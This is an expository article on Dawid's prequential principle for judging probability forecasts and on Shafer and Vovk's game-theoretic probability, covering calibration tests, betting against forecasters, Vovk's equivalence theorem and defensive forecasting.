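# Dawid's prequential principle and Shafer and Vovk's game-theoretic probability

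## Dawid's principle: judge the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed

The British statistician A. Philip Dawid proposed the prequential principle, a rule for judging probability forecasts, in the early 1980s. Under this rule, an assessor considers only the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed, and ignores the theory behind the forecasts and whatever the forecaster would have announced had events gone differently. The principle later helped inspire game-theoretic probability, in which Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk test a forecaster by betting against the forecasts.

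Weather forecasting is the usual example. Every evening a forecaster announces a chance of rain for the next day, perhaps 30 percent one evening and 60 percent the next. She uses charts and computer output, and she may have no model that she could write down. After a year there are 365 forecasts and 365 outcomes from which to judge how good the forecasts were. A textbook significance test cannot be applied, because it needs a probability distribution for the whole year's weather and she never supplied one.

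"Prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid's tutorial *Prequential Analysis* likens data to Mark Twain's view of history as "just one darned thing after another". Dawid came to the idea through twice-yearly meetings with clinicians at the Royal College of Physicians, which he recalls in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023). The clinicians wanted to use statistical decision theory to make the best use of limited resources for medical tests. They discussed probabilistic predictions, and Dawid began to ask how anyone could test one. His first answer was *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984), published in the issue marking the Royal Statistical Society's 150th anniversary, set out a prequential approach to statistical theory as a whole.

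### Forecasts and the distributions behind them

A joint distribution gives a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. Two days of weather, each rainy or dry, have four possible sequences. Suppose rain-rain and dry-dry have probability 0.4 each and the two mixed sequences 0.1 each. The marginal probability of rain on the second day, which ignores the first day's weather, is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The conditional probability of rain on the second day is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after a rainy first day and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 after a dry one. A forecaster who uses this distribution announces 0.5 for the first day, observes the weather, and then announces 0.8 or 0.2 for the second. These are one-step-ahead forecasts because each concerns only the next outcome and is made after all the earlier outcomes are known.

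A forecasting strategy is a rule that fixes the forecast for every possible past. Multiplying its conditional probabilities gives a joint distribution, and conditioning a joint distribution gives back a strategy (except after pasts with probability zero), so the two are generally equivalent. But most of a strategy's forecasts are never issued. For ten days of rain or no rain, a strategy consists of 1,023 probabilities, and the forecaster announces only ten of them, because the other 1,013 are for pasts that did not occur.

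A real forecaster probably doesn't have those other numbers at all. In a comment on Dawid's 1982 paper, Joseph Kadane objected that she would have to anticipate all future data and meteorological discoveries and say in advance how each would affect her forecasts, which he thought was beyond human capability. Vovk and Shen's *Prequential Randomness* says that to find out the numbers, someone would have to intervene each day, replace the actual outcome with the hypothetical one, let the rest of nature continue from there and record her next forecast. The paper calls this procedure "philosophically questionable".

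### The weak principle and calibration

Dawid and Vovk gave the principle its standard form in *Prequential probability* (1999). Forecaster issues a forecast p₁, Reality (which Dawid and Vovk call Nature) produces the outcome x₁, Forecaster issues p₂, and so on. The weak prequential principle requires any criterion of agreement between the two players to depend only on the sequences (p₁, p₂, …) and (x₁, x₂, …) that actually occurred, and not on the strategies, if any, that might have produced them.

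The best-known criterion of this kind is calibration. Write xᵢ = 1 for rain on day i and xᵢ = 0 for a dry day. The forecasts are calibrated if

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ) → 0 as n → ∞,

where the sum runs over the first n days. In the long run, the share of rainy days then matches the average forecast. People do achieve something like this. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) reproduces an example of Dawid's, a Chicago forecaster who issued 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976, with rain arriving about as often as the forecasts implied.

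Taken over all days at once, the requirement is weak. Where it rains on every second day, a forecaster who announces 0.5 every evening meets it perfectly while missing an obvious pattern. The remedy is to require the same convergence on subsequences i₁, i₂, … of the days:

(1/n) Σ (xᵢₖ − pᵢₖ) → 0, with k running from 1 to n.

The assessor may choose the days by any rule that does not look ahead, so that the decision to include tomorrow depends only on what is known tonight. Dawid, in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, suggests the third day after two rainy ones, when the forecast is below 0.5. With foresight the test would be worthless, since an assessor who picked out only the dry days could convict anybody. Without it the test is demanding. If two forecasters use computable methods and both stay calibrated on every subsequence that a computable rule can select, Dawid showed, their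 forecasts must converge on each other. (Whether someone ignorant of the weather could pass such tests anyway is a separate matter.)

### A criterion that breaks the weak principle

Dawid and Vovk use a coin to show what goes wrong if we compare the outcomes with the marginal probabilities, πᵢ, and require that (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − πᵢ) → 0. Forecaster believes that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias θ towards heads, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the tosses are independent given θ. Before the first toss, the probability of heads is 1/2 for every toss, and these are the marginal probabilities. But the one-step-ahead forecasts change as the outcomes are observed. After r heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (r + 1)/(n + 2).

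Suppose Forecaster's model is exactly true and θ is 0.7. The frequency of heads tends to 0.7, so the average gap between outcomes and marginals tends to 0.2, and Forecaster fails the criterion despite having a true model. But the average gap between outcomes and the forecasts actually issued goes to zero. After 7 heads in 10 tosses the forecast is 8/12, about 0.67, and after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses it is 701/1,002, just under 0.70.

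The marginal criterion also breaks the weak principle. Suppose every toss lands heads. The forecaster just described announces 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. A second forecaster had planned to read out that same list whatever the coin did, so their records are identical. The second forecaster's marginal probabilities are the numbers on the list, so the average gap shrinks to zero and she passes. The first forecaster's marginals stay at 1/2, so he fails. An assessor who has only the record cannot tell which verdict to give.

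### Why a criterion needs more: the strong principle

The weak principle is easy to obey. Dawid and Vovk observe that even a rule that passes every forecaster, or one that fails every forecaster, obeys it. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023), which builds a test from the ratio of two forecasting systems, likewise treats consistency with the principle as not enough to justify the test.

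The usual reason to hold a bad score against Forecaster is a probability calculation. In the best case, Reality draws the outcomes from some joint distribution P and Forecaster computes the forecasts from the same P. If a bad score would be very unlikely in that case, a bad score is evidence that the best case does not hold. However, the assessor does not know P and sees only a small part of it in the record. Dawid and Vovk's strong prequential principle therefore requires the probability statements behind a criterion to hold for every P, at least in the limit of a long record.

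The central theorem of Dawid's 1982 paper shows that calibration meets this demand. It covers any infinite selection of days made without foresight. Under P, the gap between outcome and forecast on each selected day has expectation zero given everything known the evening before, and variance at most 1/4. If the gap on the k-th selected day is divided by k, the variances of the divided gaps add up to at most (1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, so their running total converges to a finite value with probability 1. By a standard lemma of analysis, the average of the original gaps then converges to zero. The argument doesn't use the particular form of P.

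Kadane objected, correctly, that no finite run of outcomes constrains a limit, so no real record can violate calibration in the strict sense. A finite test has to measure the size of the accumulated gap between outcomes and forecasts. In one test that Dawid and Vovk describe, we wait until Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) reaches some large number B, then divide Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ) by √B and look the result up in a table of the standard normal distribution. If B = 100 and the forecasts are all 0.3, the wait is 477 days and the forecasts add up to 143.1. If it rained on 173 of those days, the result is 29.9/10, or about 3. Good forecasts would give a result at least this far from zero roughly 3 times in 1,000. The same table applies when the forecasts vary from day to day, whatever strategy produced them, though the normal distribution is only an approximation for finite B.

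Other tests that seem reasonable also fail the strong principle. Dawid and Vovk's Example 6 has two forecasting models for a sequence of real numbers. Both models give the first value the distribution N(0, 4/3), where N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. After that, the first model gives each value the distribution N(x/2, 1), where x is the previous value, while the second gives each value the distribution N(2, 1), independently of the earlier values. If every observed value is 4, both models forecast N(2, 1) in every round after the first. The assessor tests the last value by its significance level, which is the probability under the model of a value at least that large.

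| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule after the first value | N(half the previous value, 1) | N(2, 1) |
| Forecast issued after a 4 | N(2, 1) | N(2, 1) |
| Marginal distribution of the last value | N(0, 4/3) | N(2, 1) |
| Standard deviations from that mean to 4 | 3.46 | 2 |
| Significance level | 0.00027 | 0.023 |

The forecasts and the data are the same, yet the evidence against one model looks about 85 times stronger than the evidence against the other. The difference comes entirely from pasts that did not occur. Under the first model, the sequence was expected to hover around 0, and the test counts this against the model even though its forecasts had long since adjusted. If the assessor tests the sum of all n values instead, the discrepancy fades. The sum has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 2√n under the first model, and a mean of about 2n and a standard deviation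 of about √n under the second. The observed sum, 4n, is therefore about 2√n standard deviations above the mean under both models.

Dawid and Vovk add a super-strong principle because weather forecasters know more than the past record of rain. The probability statements must still hold when both players see further information before each round, such as temperatures, and when P also covers that information. Calibration and the normal-table test both remain valid under this extension. But Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that when a forecaster predicts a week ahead each day, results start to depend on assumptions about the underlying model. He called this an important problem and said he didn't know what to do with it.

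### Dawid's reasons, and the case for the whole model

Dawid's motives are partly philosophical. In *Research Interests*, he describes his attitude as a "positivist" emphasis on observables and credits Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist who held that probability does not exist. He sees little point in inferences about an unknown mean when nobody will ever learn whether they were right. A forecast of tomorrow's rain, by contrast, can be checked by tomorrow night. He also rejects the common idea that a "data generating process" underlies the observations. "I think there's just data," he told Vovk and Shafer. On that view there is no true P for a forecaster to match, and the strong principle makes it harmless to assume one.

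In the same conversation, held in 2022, Dawid called the principle "rather vague" and "a meta-principle more than a principle", and doubted that it had affected anyone's work apart from that of Shafer, Vovk and maybe a few others. It has had slightly more influence than that. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes his method of choosing between models by the accumulated error of their sequential predictions, and *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* applies his principles to measures of risk. These are specialist uses, though, and Dawid says that most of his colleagues think the job of statistics is to identify the underlying process, which he does not believe exists.

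Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, recalls that Dawid's argument appealed to some statisticians, himself among them, and confused others, who wanted to know what they were testing if it was not a distribution. Their question has merit, because a record of forecasts contains no parameters. On the standard position, stated by Reid and Cox (2015) in *On some principles of statistical inference*, a statistical analysis expresses its conclusions, in the first place, through interpretable parameters of a probabilistic description of the system under study.

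In Example 6, a prequential assessor cannot separate the two models as long as the values stay at 4. If the next value is 0, the first model forecasts a mean of 0 for the following round and the second forecasts a mean of 2. A scientist who wants to understand the system cares about that difference before it shows up in a forecast, and is right to examine the whole model. The weather forecaster has only her daily numbers, so in her case there is no whole model to examine.

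## Shafer and Vovk's game: betting against the forecasts

A bettor needs only the weather forecaster's daily numbers to bet against them. If she announces a 70 percent chance of rain, by her own account 0.70 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. A bettor can buy tickets if he thinks the chance is higher and sell them if he thinks it is lower. If he gets rich this way, he has evidence that the forecasts were bad. Shafer and Vovk built a theory of probability on this idea, and Dawid and Vovk used it to explain why so many criteria satisfy the strong prequential principle.

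The game has three players: Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality. Skeptic starts with a capital of K₀ = 1 in imaginary money. Each round n then has four steps:

1. Forecaster announces pₙ, the probability of rain.
2. Skeptic buys Hₙ tickets at the price pₙ. Each ticket pays 1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Hₙ can be a fraction, and a negative Hₙ means that Skeptic sells tickets.
3. Reality produces the outcome xₙ, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day.
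4. Skeptic's capital becomes Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + Hₙ(xₙ − pₙ).

All the players see every move. Skeptic may never make a bet that could put him in debt. With capital K, he can buy at most K/p tickets, because with that many he would lose everything on a dry day. He can sell at most K/(1 − p), because with that many he would lose everything if it rained. Without this limit, he could double his stake after each loss until he won, and we could learn nothing about the forecasts from his profit.

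Each bet is fair by Forecaster's probability p, because Skeptic gains H(1 − p) with probability p and loses Hp with probability 1 − p, so his expected gain is zero. If the forecasts are good, a bettor who risks one unit on such bets should not end up with a hundred. Shafer (2018), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, calls this Ville's principle, after the French mathematician Jean Ville: a strategy will not multiply the capital it risks by a large factor. The older Cournot's principle holds that an event with very small probability, chosen in advance, will not happen. The two are equivalent when there is a full probability distribution, but Ville's principle also works when Forecaster supplies only prices. The principle isn't a theorem, and Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *Probability and Finance as a Game*, place their version of it outside the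 mathematics, as a link between the prices and the world.

None of the four steps uses a joint distribution, so Forecaster can choose each pₙ however she likes. She can even give a bound instead of an exact probability. In one of Dawid and Vovk's games, she announces an interval for tomorrow's temperature and gives odds of at least 99 to 1 that the temperature will fall inside it. Skeptic can then pay 0.01 for a ticket that returns 1 if the temperature falls outside the interval. He can't sell such tickets, because "at least 99 to 1" commits Forecaster only to selling them.

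### Forty days at 70 percent

Suppose the forecast is 0.7 every evening for 40 days and rain falls on 20 of them. Skeptic thinks that the chance of rain is q = 0.5 and bets

H = K(q − p)/(p(1 − p)).

On the first evening this is −0.2/0.21, so he sells about 0.95 tickets. If it rains, he loses 0.3 on each and his capital falls to 0.714. If it stays dry, he keeps 0.7 on each and his capital rises to 1.667. In general, the rule multiplies capital by q/p on a wet day and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) on a dry one. After 20 days of each kind, Skeptic has (0.714 × 1.667)²⁰, or about 32.7. The order of the days doesn't affect this final figure, though if all the wet days came first, his capital would fall to about 0.001 before recovering.

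The result depends on the q that Skeptic chooses. The last column shows what the result would have been if it had rained on 28 of the 40 days, as the forecasts implied.

| Skeptic's q | Factor on a wet day | Factor on a dry day | Capital after 20 wet days of 40 | Capital after 28 wet days of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.714 | 1.667 | 32.7 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.857 | 1.333 | 14.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 1.143 | 0.667 | 0.004 | 0.32 |

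Ville's inequality lets us turn 32.7 into a probability. If the forecasts are the true conditional probabilities, the probability that non-negative capital starting at 1 ever reaches C is at most 1/C. To prove it, suppose Skeptic stops betting as soon as he has at least C. His bets are all fair, so his expected capital after any number of rounds is still 1. His capital is never negative, and it is at least C if he has stopped, so his expected capital is at least C times the probability that he has stopped by then. That probability therefore can't exceed 1/C.

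For C = 32.7 the bound is about 0.031. A textbook test gives a stronger result from the same record. If the assessor fixes the length of the record at 40 days in advance and treats the days as independent, the probability of 20 or fewer wet days, with a 0.7 chance of rain each day, is about 0.006. The game's bound is weaker, but it covers every moment of the game, so Skeptic can check his capital every evening and stop whenever he likes. The same bound also holds when the forecasts vary from day to day.

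Skeptic, like an assessor choosing days for a calibration test, may not use foresight. In this record, q = 0.5 is exactly the share of wet days and would have earned more than any other constant q, so an assessor who picked it after counting the wet days could not use the inequality. With complete hindsight, she could stake everything on the right side every day and claim to have turned 1 into 36 trillion. Shafer observes that the need to fix a test in advance is harder to overlook in a betting test than in an ordinary one, because nobody can carry out a betting strategy without specifying it first.

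### Farthingales and upper probability

Once Skeptic fixes a strategy that uses only the record, his capital is a function V of the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed. Dawid and Vovk call such a function a farthingale. For every past and every forecast p that might come next, it satisfies

V(past) = p · V(past, p, 1) + (1 − p) · V(past, p, 0).

The name "farthingale" is a play on "martingale", the usual term for a bettor's capital in a fair game. A martingale is fair under one joint distribution fixed in advance, whereas a farthingale is fair at whatever odds Forecaster announces. Dawid and Vovk note that every positive farthingale starting at 1 works like the example above: Skeptic bets against Forecaster by backing a rival forecast q, and each outcome multiplies his capital by the probability q gave it divided by the probability p gave it. If both take their forecasts from joint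 distributions, Skeptic's capital is the likelihood ratio, the standard statistical measure of how far the data favour one distribution over another.

Farthingales make it possible to define probability without assuming a distribution. An event is now a set of possible records, each a sequence of forecasts and outcomes. It has game-theoretic probability zero if Skeptic has a strategy that starts with 1, never risks debt and makes him infinitely rich whenever the event happens. For other events, the upper probability is the least starting capital from which Skeptic can be sure of reaching 1 whenever the event happens, again without risking debt. (Strictly it is the greatest lower bound of such capitals.)

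Skeptic needs to start with only 1/4 to have at least 1 if the event "the first two forecasts are both at most 1/2, and rain follows both" happens. If the first forecast is at most 1/2, he buys half a ticket for at most 1/4, and if it rains he has at least 1/2. If the second forecast is also at most 1/2, he buys a whole ticket, and if it rains again he has at least 1. If either forecast is above 1/2, the event can no longer happen and he stops betting.

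The event's lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability that it doesn't happen. Here it is zero, because Forecaster might announce 0.9 every evening. Without a strategy for Forecaster, there is generally no reason to call any single number between the lower and upper probabilities the event's probability.

### From a winning strategy to an ordinary theorem

In Dawid and Vovk's game, Skeptic (whom they call Statistician) plays for a property E of the record, such as calibration. He wins if his capital never goes below zero and either E holds or his capital tends to infinity. He has a winning strategy for calibration that is simple enough to write down.

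Suppose the bettor keeps an account with balance K and buys εK tickets each round, where ε is a small number. Each round multiplies the balance by 1 + ε(xₙ − pₙ). The logarithm of 1 + t is at least t − t² whenever t is at least −1/2, so after n rounds the logarithm of the account's growth factor is at least εS − ε²n, where S is the sum of the gaps between outcomes and forecasts. If the average gap S/n is at least 2ε, the account has grown by a factor of at least exp(ε²n). With ε = 0.1, an average gap of 0.2 over 1,000 days multiplies the money by at least e¹⁰, about 22,000.

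Skeptic doesn't know the gap's size or sign in advance, so he splits his capital among accounts with ε = ±1/2, ±1/4, ±1/8 and so on. If the average gap fails to converge to zero, at least one account grows without bound. Each time an account passes 2, he can set 1 aside and keep betting with the rest, so his total wealth tends to infinity. Forecaster and Reality can therefore prevent this only if the forecasts are calibrated.

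The ordinary theorem follows when Reality draws the outcomes from any joint distribution P and Forecaster announces P's conditional probabilities. By Ville's inequality, Skeptic's capital reaches C with probability at most 1/C, for every C, so it tends to infinity with probability zero. Since Skeptic's strategy guarantees that either his capital tends to infinity or E holds, E holds with probability 1 under P.

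Skeptic's strategy didn't depend on P, so the conclusion holds for every P, as the strong principle requires. Dawid and Vovk find winning strategies for many other criteria, including the law of the iterated logarithm, which bounds how far the accumulated gap can stray as the record grows. They treat the test based on the normal distribution similarly, with small starting capitals in place of infinite wealth. On their account, so many criteria satisfy the strong principle because a betting strategy underlies each one.

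### Vovk's equivalence theorem

For binary outcomes, every probability-zero result has such a strategy. Vovk (2009), in *Prequential probability: game-theoretic = measure-theoretic*, compared the upper probability of the event E with the largest probability that any forecasting strategy gives to E in ordinary probability theory. If Forecaster follows a strategy φ, the corresponding joint distribution gives E a probability. The assessor doesn't know φ, so she uses the largest probability over all strategies. If that probability is tiny and E happens, she can reject every strategy that might have produced the forecasts.

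By Vovk's theorem, this largest probability equals the upper probability from the betting game for every analytic set E. The analytic sets include all the Borel sets, the events that standard probability theory deals with, so the restriction excludes nothing of practical interest. In the example, a strategy that always announces 1/2 gives the event a probability of 1/4. No strategy gives it more, because both forecasts have to be at most 1/2. The largest probability is therefore 1/4, the same as the capital Skeptic needed.

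One half of the theorem follows from Ville's inequality and holds for any set E. Suppose that Skeptic can start with capital a and reach 1 whenever E happens. Let any strategy φ supply the forecasts, and let Reality draw the outcomes from the corresponding distribution. Skeptic's capital is then an ordinary martingale, so it reaches 1 with probability at most a. Since it reaches 1 whenever E happens, E has probability at most a under φ. This holds for every φ and every starting capital a that lets Skeptic do this, so the largest probability of E can't exceed its upper probability.

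The other half is harder. Vovk begins with events that depend on finitely many rounds and works backwards. Each complete record has the value 1 if it belongs to E and 0 if it doesn't. The value of a shorter record is the maximum of pW₁ + (1 − p)W₀ over all forecasts p, where W₁ and W₀ are the values after rain and after a dry day. In the example, the value after a first forecast of at most 1/2 and a wet day is 1/2, and the value at the start is half of that, 1/4. This starting value is enough capital for Skeptic, since it covers him against the worst forecast at each step. It is also the probability of E under a strategy that always announces that worst forecast. So the two numbers are equal for these events, provided that E is closed, which ensures that a worst forecast exists.

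Vovk then extends the result to closed events that involve infinitely many rounds. Such an event is the limit of a shrinking sequence of finite-round events, each with its own worst-case strategy. These strategies have a subsequence that converges to a limiting strategy, under which E has the required probability. Finally, Vovk uses a theorem of Gustave Choquet's to approximate analytic sets from the inside by closed ones, which requires both kinds of probability to behave well under limits. He checks this for the betting version by showing that, as a record in E unfolds, the capital Skeptic would need in order to win from that point on tends to 1, except on a set of records with game-theoretic probability zero.

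The paper describes several limits of the theorem. Its strategies φ respond only to past outcomes, while a meteorologist also looks at temperatures and winds. Vovk says the proof still works if both sides see an extra signal with finitely many possible values before each forecast. The theorem extends to any finite number of possible outcomes, but he left wider classes of outcome open. It is also mainly an existence result, and applying it to calibration yields a betting strategy far more complicated than the one with separate accounts.

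In *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, Frongillo (2025) uses a two-player game to explain why the two numbers agree. Gambler chooses a betting strategy, and World chooses a probability distribution over the outcomes. World receives 1 if E happens and pays Gambler's winnings whether or not it does. World tries to maximize its expected total, and Gambler tries to minimize it. If Gambler chooses first, the lowest expected total he can guarantee is the upper probability. If World chooses first, its best choice is a distribution that makes Gambler's bets fair, and its expected total is the largest probability that such a distribution gives to E. The easy half of Vovk's theorem follows because choosing second is never a disadvantage. The hard half is that choosing second gives no advantage in this game, so the two numbers are equal.

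Frongillo finds the same structure in Pascal and Fermat's 1654 correspondence. In his version, a player must win two more even matches to take a $100 prize. Pascal worked backwards. The position would be worth $50 after one win, so it is worth $25 now. Fermat counted one favourable case out of four. Pascal's method gives Gambler's best strategy, and Fermat's gives World's best distribution.

Frongillo's new result is a general theorem for finitely many rounds that allows infinitely many possible outcomes in each round, under some conditions on the bets. Shafer and Vovk's 2019 book has a comparable theorem for infinitely many rounds, but it requires a finite set of outcomes. Frongillo leaves open the case with infinitely many rounds and infinitely many outcomes, and conjectures that a more general theorem exists. He marks the paper as work in progress and warns that "mistakes are likely",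 so his theorem is best treated as provisional.

### Ville, Dawid and the two books

Shafer and Vovk say that the most essential elements of their framework were already in Ville's 1939 book, *Étude critique de la notion de collectif*. Richard von Mises had defined randomness by the failure of gambling systems in which the gambler only chooses which trials to bet on. Ville showed by example that this was too narrow, and allowed the gambler to vary his stakes. He also proved that, for one fixed forecasting strategy, the events of probability zero are exactly those on which a gambler can become infinitely rich.

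Dawid applied the idea to forecasts with no known strategy behind them. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) is mostly about calibration on selected subsequences, in the manner of von Mises, but in one short passage Dawid proposes that forecasts agree with outcomes if every computable farthingale stays bounded. In their 2022 conversation, Vovk told Dawid that the remark had seemed like an afterthought. Dawid couldn't recall how he had come across Ville. He said he had wanted computability only because it gave him a countable list of tests. He needed a countable list because countably many events of probability 1 still have probability 1 together, which may not hold for uncountably many.

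Vovk's *A logic of probability, with application to the foundations of statistics* (1993) dropped the algorithms. Vovk presented it as a development of Dawid's ideas based on a variant of Ville's principle. He and Dawid published the three-player game in 1999, and Shafer and Vovk published their first book, *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!*, in 2001. Their second book, *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance*, appeared in May 2019, according to the website of the Game-Theoretic Probability and Finance Project.

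Shafer proved a version of the equivalence theorem for finitely many rounds in 1996. Vovk and Shen proved an algorithmic version in 2008 and asked whether a non-algorithmic version also held. Vovk answered their question with his theorem a few months later.

In the same conversation, Shafer asked Dawid whether he regarded the approach of the two books as fully prequential. Dawid called it "essentially completely prequential" and added that in a game-theoretic setting the prequential principle "isn't a principle, because you can't avoid it", since an assessor has only the outcomes to compare with the forecasts. He was speaking to the books' authors, one of them his co-author, but the rules of the game support his claim, as long as Skeptic bases his bets on the moves he has seen. If Skeptic were shown Forecaster's whole strategy and chose his bets accordingly, two forecasters with identical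 records could again receive different verdicts.

### Old results in a new language?

Dawid and Vovk anticipated the complaint that prequential games only restate familiar theorems, and conceded that there is "some truth in this". They replied that the new language makes clear how few assumptions a result needs, and that it holds whatever the underlying distribution. They put most weight on the fact that the results keep the same meaning when nobody wants to assume a distribution at all. If a weather forecaster's numbers are not calibrated, Skeptic can make a fortune by betting against her forecasts, and this argument needs no probability model of the weather.

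Vovk's theorem strengthens the complaint in one respect. With binary outcomes, an event is improbable under the betting approach only if it is improbable under every forecasting strategy, so the betting approach gives no grounds for rejecting a forecaster whom the ordinary approach would accept. Frongillo, who favours the betting approach, adds that its advocates sometimes overstate the contrast. The ordinary law of large numbers doesn't require a fully specified distribution either, because it holds for a family of distributions.

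A betting strategy contains information that a probability does not. A failure of calibration and a failure of the law of the iterated logarithm both have probability zero, yet Skeptic needs different bets to profit from each. Dawid and Vovk suggest that one could also rank such failures by how fast his capital grows. An assessor can also apply a strategy to a real record, one forecast at a time, without knowing how the forecaster arrives at her probabilities.

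## What passing the tests shows about a forecaster

When dry and rainy days alternate, a forecaster who announces a 0.5 probability of rain every evening is calibrated but misses the pattern. A bettor who has noticed it can stake all his money on the correct outcome each evening at even odds, doubling it each time and turning 1 into 1,024 after ten rounds.

Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters of a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. One forecasts 0.5 every day, and the other forecasts each outcome correctly. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second. The first forecaster lacks resolution, the term Vovk uses in *Predictions as statements and decisions* for how closely forecasts follow the relevant information, which here is whether the day's number is odd or even.

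This forecaster would fail a test of calibration on just the odd-numbered days. But with only two such tests, every forecaster fails at least one on some sequence of weather. A small change in the rules then lets a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather pass nearly any set of tests.

### No forecaster is calibrated on every sequence

Dawid's 1982 theorem implies that a forecaster who works from a joint distribution must be certain that she will be calibrated. Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some distribution would be calibrated on every sequence. Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no distribution is. In his proof, the probability of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it, so among the days with a given forecast, the share of wet days tends to a number other than that forecast.

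Dawid's comment on Oakes has a simpler version, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. On days with forecasts below 0.5 it always rains, so outcome minus forecast is always above 0.5. On the other days it never rains, and the difference is always −0.5 or lower. At least one of the two groups contains infinitely many days, and the forecasts are not calibrated on that group. This can happen even if the weather doesn't respond to the forecasts. If the forecaster uses no randomness, past outcomes determine her forecasts, so the rule describes one particular sequence of weather, and she fails if that sequence occurs.

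In *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, Vovk and Shafer (2005) give a betting strategy that doubles Skeptic's capital every round in such weather by buying tickets when the forecast is below 0.5 and selling them otherwise. They trace the argument to Hilary Putnam in 1963.

Belot goes further in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, showing that the sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated form a "meagre" set, which topologists treat as negligible. Suppose two people take turns choosing blocks of weather. If the second follows Dawid's rule for long enough on each turn, she can spoil the forecaster's calibration again and again, whatever the first person does. The forecaster's own distribution gives the same set probability 1, and Belot asks whether such confidence can be rational. That is a fair question, but "typical" in the topologist's sense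 implies nothing about probability, so the result gives a weather forecaster no reason to expect failure.

### Defensive forecasting

Dawid's rule depends on a sharp threshold at 0.5. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) shows what a forecaster can do when the bets against her vary continuously with her forecast. Skeptic now moves first in each round, announcing a continuous function S(p), the number of tickets he will buy at each possible price p. Forecaster then chooses p, and Reality, knowing p, chooses the outcome x. Skeptic's capital changes by S(p)(x − p).

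Forecaster can stop this capital from ever growing:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, she announces that p. Skeptic makes no bet.
- If S is always positive, she announces 1. The change is S(1)(x − 1), which is zero or negative because x is at most 1.
- If S is always negative, she announces 0. The change is S(0)x, which is also zero or negative.

A continuous function can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so there are no other cases. The proof requires no assumptions about the weather.

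If Skeptic's strategy is S(p) = 0.7 − p, he buys tickets when the price p is below 0.7 and sells when it is above. At a price of 0.5, he would buy 0.2 tickets and gain 0.1 if it rained. Forecaster announces 0.7 instead, so Skeptic makes no trade.

In effect, she has adopted Skeptic's opinion. The same happens with the betting rule from the forty-day example, where Skeptic backs a rival forecast q and bets nothing when the price is q. If he divides his money among several such rivals, his bets cancel when the price is the average of their forecasts, weighted by the capital each has earned so far. Her next forecast therefore moves towards those of rivals who have done well against her past forecasts, so she learns about the weather from the bets.

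How good her forecasts are depends on which bets she defends against. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, a tutorial on these methods, begin with plain calibration over all days. For this test, the method reduces to forecasting for tomorrow whatever happened today, and after T days the average forecast is within 1/T of the share of wet days. On the alternating sequence, this forecaster has excellent calibration even though she is certain and wrong every day after the first.

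The tutorial's general method starts from a list of features, numbers that describe the situation and perhaps the forecast itself. Write Φ for this list on a given day. Forecaster keeps a running total of (x − p)Φ over the past, and chooses the next p so that the new error cannot point in the same direction as the total. The function that she needs to bring to zero is

S(p) = Σ (xₛ − pₛ) ⟨Φ(p), Φₛ⟩,

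where the sum runs over past days s and the angle brackets measure how similar the two days' features are. If Φ never has length greater than M, the squared length of the total grows by at most M² a day. After T days, the average error therefore has length at most M/√T. With M = 1 and 10,000 days, that is 0.01.

This forecaster does better on the alternating weather if she has two features, one that marks days after rain and one that marks days after a dry day. When past errors give no guidance, she follows the tutorial's rule and announces 1. She is right on the second day, wrong on the third, and right on every day after that. She is using the same method that failed every day, but it now defends against a better test.

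Vovk and colleagues tested a version that gives more weight to errors from past forecasts close to the p under consideration. They ran it on 1,000 random bits, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. During the random stretch, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which roughly follows the share of ones so far. Its forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. They rose again when the ones began, but slowed around 0.5.

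Perdomo and Recht also explain what the guarantee means for someone who uses the forecasts. For a large class of quantities that depend on the features, forecasts and outcomes, the average over the record is nearly what it would be if each outcome had been a coin flip with the announced probability, even if the outcomes are not random. Forecaster does not have to find the zero of S exactly. They note, citing a 2025 paper by Dwork and colleagues, that a quick binary search for an approximate zero preserves the 1/√T rate.

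### Sharp thresholds and randomised forecasts

Dawid's rule still makes a defensive forecaster's forecasts miscalibrated. If her calibration tests are fine enough, her forecasts approach 0.5. It then rains after every forecast just below 0.5 and stays dry after the others. But Skeptic can't exploit this with a bet that varies continuously with the forecast, because the bet is almost the same at 0.4999 as at 0.5001. Vovk and colleagues add that nobody who reads the forecasts with finite precision could detect the miscalibration.

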